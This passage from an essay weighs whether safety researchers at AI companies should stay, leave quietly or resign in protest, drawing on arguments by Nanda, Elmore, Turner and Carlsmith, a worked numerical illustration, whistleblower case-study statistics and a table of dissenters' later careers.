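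Assessors are less likely than employees to worry about losing their shares, and they can ask for data that a single researcher would never see. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors, which have few staff. METR had earlier declined to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. Six assessors are also unlikely to hear a manager tell someone in a meeting to skip a test.

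Assessors would be much more useful if employees could tell them where to look. The institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for protecting staff who report risks to outside AI safety bodies, so an employee there has some basis for taking a concern to METR. It gave OpenAI 0, so an employee there should get written permission before telling an assessor anything confidential.

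## Staying, leaving quietly or leaving in protest

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave much the same account of the danger at Anthropic, but Coxon resigned in protest and Hubinger kept his job. Safety researchers disagree about which of the two choices to follow. Those who favour staying warn that leaving on bad terms would end their influence, while those who favour leaving doubt that insiders have much influence.

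### The case for keeping influence

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) urged employees who think the race to build AGI is unacceptably dangerous to say so publicly and call for a ban. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind, apparently Neel Nanda, refused. He wrote in the discussion under the piece that such a statement would probably either go unnoticed or annoy people at the company and reduce his influence there. He also thought a ban was politically unlikely.

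He called dealing with a company's press office "a repeated game", meaning that the same people keep dealing with each other, so each can later punish the other for what they do now. Managers can likewise leave an adviser out of the next meeting if she embarrasses them.

Nanda described this influence in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. He recommended becoming a trusted technical adviser who points out scaremongering, so that managers listen when a danger is real. A few senior people make the case to the rest of the company, and their teams supply the evidence. Before a company adopts a safety technique, its engineers want to know whether it works, how much it harms the product, what it costs to run and how much code they would have to change. They are much more likely to accept code the safety team has already written than a request to write it themselves.

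An outside critic can do little of this work, but it mostly concerns how to make a model safer and has less to do with whether to build or sell it. The interviewer asked Nanda about the doubts of METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who thought that researchers who join a company hoping to steer its big decisions spend most of their time on research and may lack the political skills they need. Nanda saw some truth in this and said people do much better if they arrive with a plan.

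A company will also usually replace someone who leaves, perhaps with a person who cares less about safety. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), Holly Elmore, an activist for a pause in AI development, told safety-minded staff to quit. When a commenter raised the problem of replacement, she replied that almost nothing would change at the companies, because they follow their own plans whoever fills those jobs. She and Nanda may both be right, but about different decisions. An engineer who writes a good monitoring system can make a product safer even without the power to delay its release.

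### Turner's objection

Alex Turner tried to change Google's Pentagon contract from inside and left when he failed. He argues that a pledge loses its worth if its signatories never act on it. In 2018, Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean and others promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks a signatory whose company sells unrestricted AI to the military has three honest options: explain how staying fits the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. He writes that signatories who do none of these show everyone they deal with that they won't act even when their clearest limit is crossed, so "the next commitment they make is worth less."

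Turner also rejects the idea that safety-minded people should keep "a seat at the table". According to Hassabis, Google's 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust, but later focused on building trust and having a say in decisions. Twelve years after the sale, Google signed a Pentagon contract without making any binding concession to the staff who objected. Turner asks when insiders could win a binding clause if they could not win one on so clear an issue.

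One contract is limited evidence, however. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, though he thinks Google's terms were close to the worst he could imagine. The contract was also an unusually hard test of insiders' influence, because the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Insiders who couldn't change the contract might still influence many smaller decisions about how Google tests and monitors its models.

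Turner's point about pledges is harder to answer, because the repeated game also works against people who always stay. A manager who has seen a researcher accept every earlier decision has little reason to fear that she will quit over the next one. But the point applies mainly to people who made a specific promise, and most safety staff have not made one. Hassabis and Dean could also say that supplying a general-purpose model does not count as supporting the development of autonomous weapons. This is the first of Turner's three options, but they would have to defend it publicly.

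Turner thinks society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, and does not conclude that more people should resign.

### Speaking out without leaving

Hubinger could state his opinion without giving up his job. Bagiński and Buteau wanted people like him to speak up so that others who privately agree would learn how many share their view. They also argued that silence gives cover to people who join AI companies for other reasons.

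The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. Before starting, he agreed that Anthropic would approve his public writing about his own work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that if he couldn't do the writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

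He used that freedom at once in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more and wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined anyway because he thought the world was better off with Anthropic than without it. Even if he was wrong about that, he thought working there could be right if his own contribution did more good than harm. Critics can object that a respected philosopher's name helps Anthropic recruit, no matter what he writes. Carlsmith acknowledged that his move might make people trust the company too much, and published his disagreements with the company partly for that reason.

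An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable went further in the discussion of Bagiński and Buteau's post, saying that stopping AI progress worldwide for a few decades would be much better than the present course. The employee found it fairly easy to say this inside the company, and would probably quit if large numbers of people at other companies felt the same, but did not believe they did. If many people reason this way, they may all stay while each waits for the others. This is a good reason for employees to say publicly what would make them leave.

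People disagree about how many employees would have to speak out to make a difference. One critic of the companies thought that even 12 respected people at a single company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The Google DeepMind researcher doubted that a handful would matter, and said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees across the industry publicly asked for everyone, including their own company, to stop. Many times that number signed the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but it did not ask anyone to stop, so it does not settle the disagreement. The response to Hubinger gives the critic some support, since a few blunt posts from people still at Anthropic drew a great deal of attention.

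### Leaving quietly

A researcher can also leave without criticising anyone. She keeps her friends and professional contacts, and she may still be able to work with the company from outside. Barnes signed OpenAI's exit agreement, and the company now lets METR examine its work. But an outside tester that depends on a company's permission has reasons to avoid a public dispute with that company.

The public learns almost nothing from a quiet departure, and the company can explain it however it likes. Someone who leaves quietly may still speak later, as Ilya Sutskever did at Elon Musk's trial. But few will get such an opportunity, and the decision that worried them may be long past by then.

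### A worked illustration

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a safety researcher has a 5 percent chance each year of changing one important decision at her company, and expects to stay for six years. On average, she would change 0.30 decisions in that time. If she attacks the company publicly now, she has a 20 percent chance of changing one decision, but she loses all her influence inside. That gives an average of 0.20 decisions, so she would expect to change more by staying.

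Each of the other rows changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Decisions changed if she stays and keeps quiet | Decisions changed if she speaks out now |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Her yearly chance is only 2 percent | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| The public act has only a 5 percent chance | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| The company will make all its important decisions within two years | 0.10 | 0.20 |
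| She keeps half her influence after speaking | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Her replacement has a 2 percent yearly chance | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Dividing the public act's chance of success by her yearly chance gives its worth in years of influence, which is four in the original example. If she expects less than four more years of influence, she should speak now. A public act could also be worth more than one company decision if it led to a law covering every developer.

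The choice depends most on her yearly chance, which she multiplies by six and can hardly measure. If the true figure is 3 percent instead of 5, staying is worth 0.18 and speaking out is better. She cannot see what her managers would have decided without her, and she may overestimate her influence because it is pleasant to believe that they listened. The chance that speaking out works is also uncertain, because the attention it gets depends partly on timing, which she cannot control.

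She could also stay for six years and speak out as she leaves. If waiting carried no risk, this would be worth 0.50, more than the values in either column. But she may no longer want to speak by then, or it may be too late to help. If her yearly chance is 2 percent, waiting is better than speaking now only if there is more than a 40 percent chance that she will still speak out and that it will still work as well.

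### Pay, friends and limits set in advance

People who work at an AI company for years may come to see it differently, and Elmore thinks this is almost inevitable. She wrote that one person who joins a company of a thousand will not influence it: "The influence goes entirely the other way." She added that people who merely hope to be hired by an AI company, or whose friends work at one, also keep quiet about the danger.

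A commenter named Jason, who took no position on whether people should quit, made a more careful version of Elmore's argument. He said people may underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgement, and overestimate how much they influence their colleagues. He suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, said Elmore's claim that insiders inevitably get corrupted did not match his impression of the people involved. He also thought that experience at a company gives people more expertise and a better platform for talking about the risks.

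Even people who defend working at AI companies accept that it can make independent thinking harder. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a 2024 guide from 80,000 Hours, lists financial and social incentives among the things that could make it harder to think objectively about risk. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he found it "a bit hard" to hold a very different view from the people around him. He advised anyone who found this at least as hard as he did not to join a company with little interest in safety.

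Equity creates a more direct conflict. A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking Anthropic shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train or release. Saying so could cost him a great deal of money. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the shares lose their value. That makes resigning easier, but he would still be richer if the company did well. Refusing the shares or selling them as soon as possible would reduce the conflict further.

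There is little direct evidence on how much any of this changes people's views. Samuel Marks has said that Anthropic's more senior employees are more worried. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, since senior staff generally have the most equity and the longest friendships at work. But Elmore could reply that the job affects what people do more than what they believe, so an employee can be very frightened and still keep working there.

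As precautions, Jason suggested that staff live well below their salaries, save the rest and keep enough friends outside the company that they would not be lonely if they left. They could also announce in advance "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", at which they would commit to leaving. Deciding early helps because the researcher does not yet have a large block of shares at stake or a manager she likes asking her to be patient.

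A limit only helps if she can tell when the company has crossed it. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is too vague, because the job may have changed how she judges recklessness. "I will leave if the company releases a model without the biological weapons test it promised for this one" is much better, because it names a particular test and so still applies if the company rewrites its policy, as Google did when it dropped its promise on weapons. A precise limit can prove foolish, for instance if a better test replaces the old one. She can allow for that by promising either to leave or to explain publicly why she has changed her mind, which is close to what Turner asks of people who sign pledges.

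### What happened to other whistleblowers

The best recent evidence on the harm people suffer for speaking out comes from other industries. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, published in March 2026, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. The researchers spent one and a half to three hours on each case, collecting 58 facts from interviews, news reports and academic work.

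They give ranges because some cases were unclear:

| Outcome | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Suffered some retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Damaged their career | 43–57% |
| Helped their career | 17–30% |
| Saw little or no effect on their career | 23–40% |

Half of them first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their final report to an outsider. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, 868 cases from a British advice line for whistleblowers. People generally raised the problem at least twice inside the organisation before going outside, if they went outside at all, and tended to look for a more independent listener each time. This suggests that many people who end up breaking with their organisation did not set out to do so.

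Beri and Baker warn that their sample favours famous cases, which probably inflates the figures for retaliation. A reporter is more likely to write about an engineer who was fired than about one whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem. A broader survey supports this. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed more than 40,000 federal employees. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified, about a third said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. Federal employees are harder to fire than AI researchers, so the risk at an AI company could well be higher.

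Their sample also includes only people whose reports had some effect on the wrongdoing, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that speaking out succeeds, which is the number the worked illustration most needed for the option of going public. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. These figures are discouraging but hard to interpret, because many of the tips were worthless, others were still under review, and a useful report earns no award if the penalties are too small.

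Retaliation may also be only part of the harm whistleblowers suffer. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) studied 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies, and half of them described stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Yet Beri and Baker found that at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers they studied had acted partly for moral reasons, so the prospect of harm evidently does not stop everyone.

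At least 77 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the problem while they still worked for the organisation, but the AI researchers Coxon and Jan Leike made their accusations as they resigned, when their employers could no longer fire them. People in their position have more to fear from losing shares, being sued or having their former employer privately criticise them to a future one.

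### What the AI dissenters did next

Most of the best-known AI dissenters found other work or started something of their own.

| Person | How they left | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google dismissed her, December 2020 | Founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit, a year later |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google fired her, February 2021 | Joined Hugging Face later that year |
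| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned from OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI fired him, April 2024 | Founded an investment fund focused on AI |
| Jan Leike | Resigned from OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic the same month; still there in July 2026 |
| William Saunders | Left OpenAI, then signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024 | Working at Anthropic by July 2026 |
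| Devin Kim | xAI fired him, by his account, September 2025 | Became president of the Center for AI Safety by June 2026 |
| Mrinank Sharma | Resigned from Anthropic, February 2026 | Planned to study poetry |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Became an independent researcher, unemployed when he published his account |
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic, September 2026 | Was due to testify to the New York City Council on October 5 |

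Coxon testified at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

These careers would be a poor guide for an ordinary employee. The people in the table are known because their disputes made the news, and publicity helps someone who wants to found a nonprofit or raise money. Outsiders can't tell what happened to the anonymous signatories of the Right to Warn letter. Many of the ten also had rare skills at a time when AI companies were competing hard for staff. Mills pointed out that other AI researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, so they had presumably earned shares to live on. A junior engineer with no savings and a visa tied to her job would be taking a much larger risk.

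The table also cannot show what these people would have achieved by staying. Leike gave up his influence over OpenAI's models for influence over Anthropic's, and it is unclear whether that was better for the world. He and Saunders could move because a rival wanted people who took safety seriously, so criticising OpenAI did not shut them out of the industry. A researcher who objects to the race itself, as Coxon did, would have to stop working for any company taking part in it.
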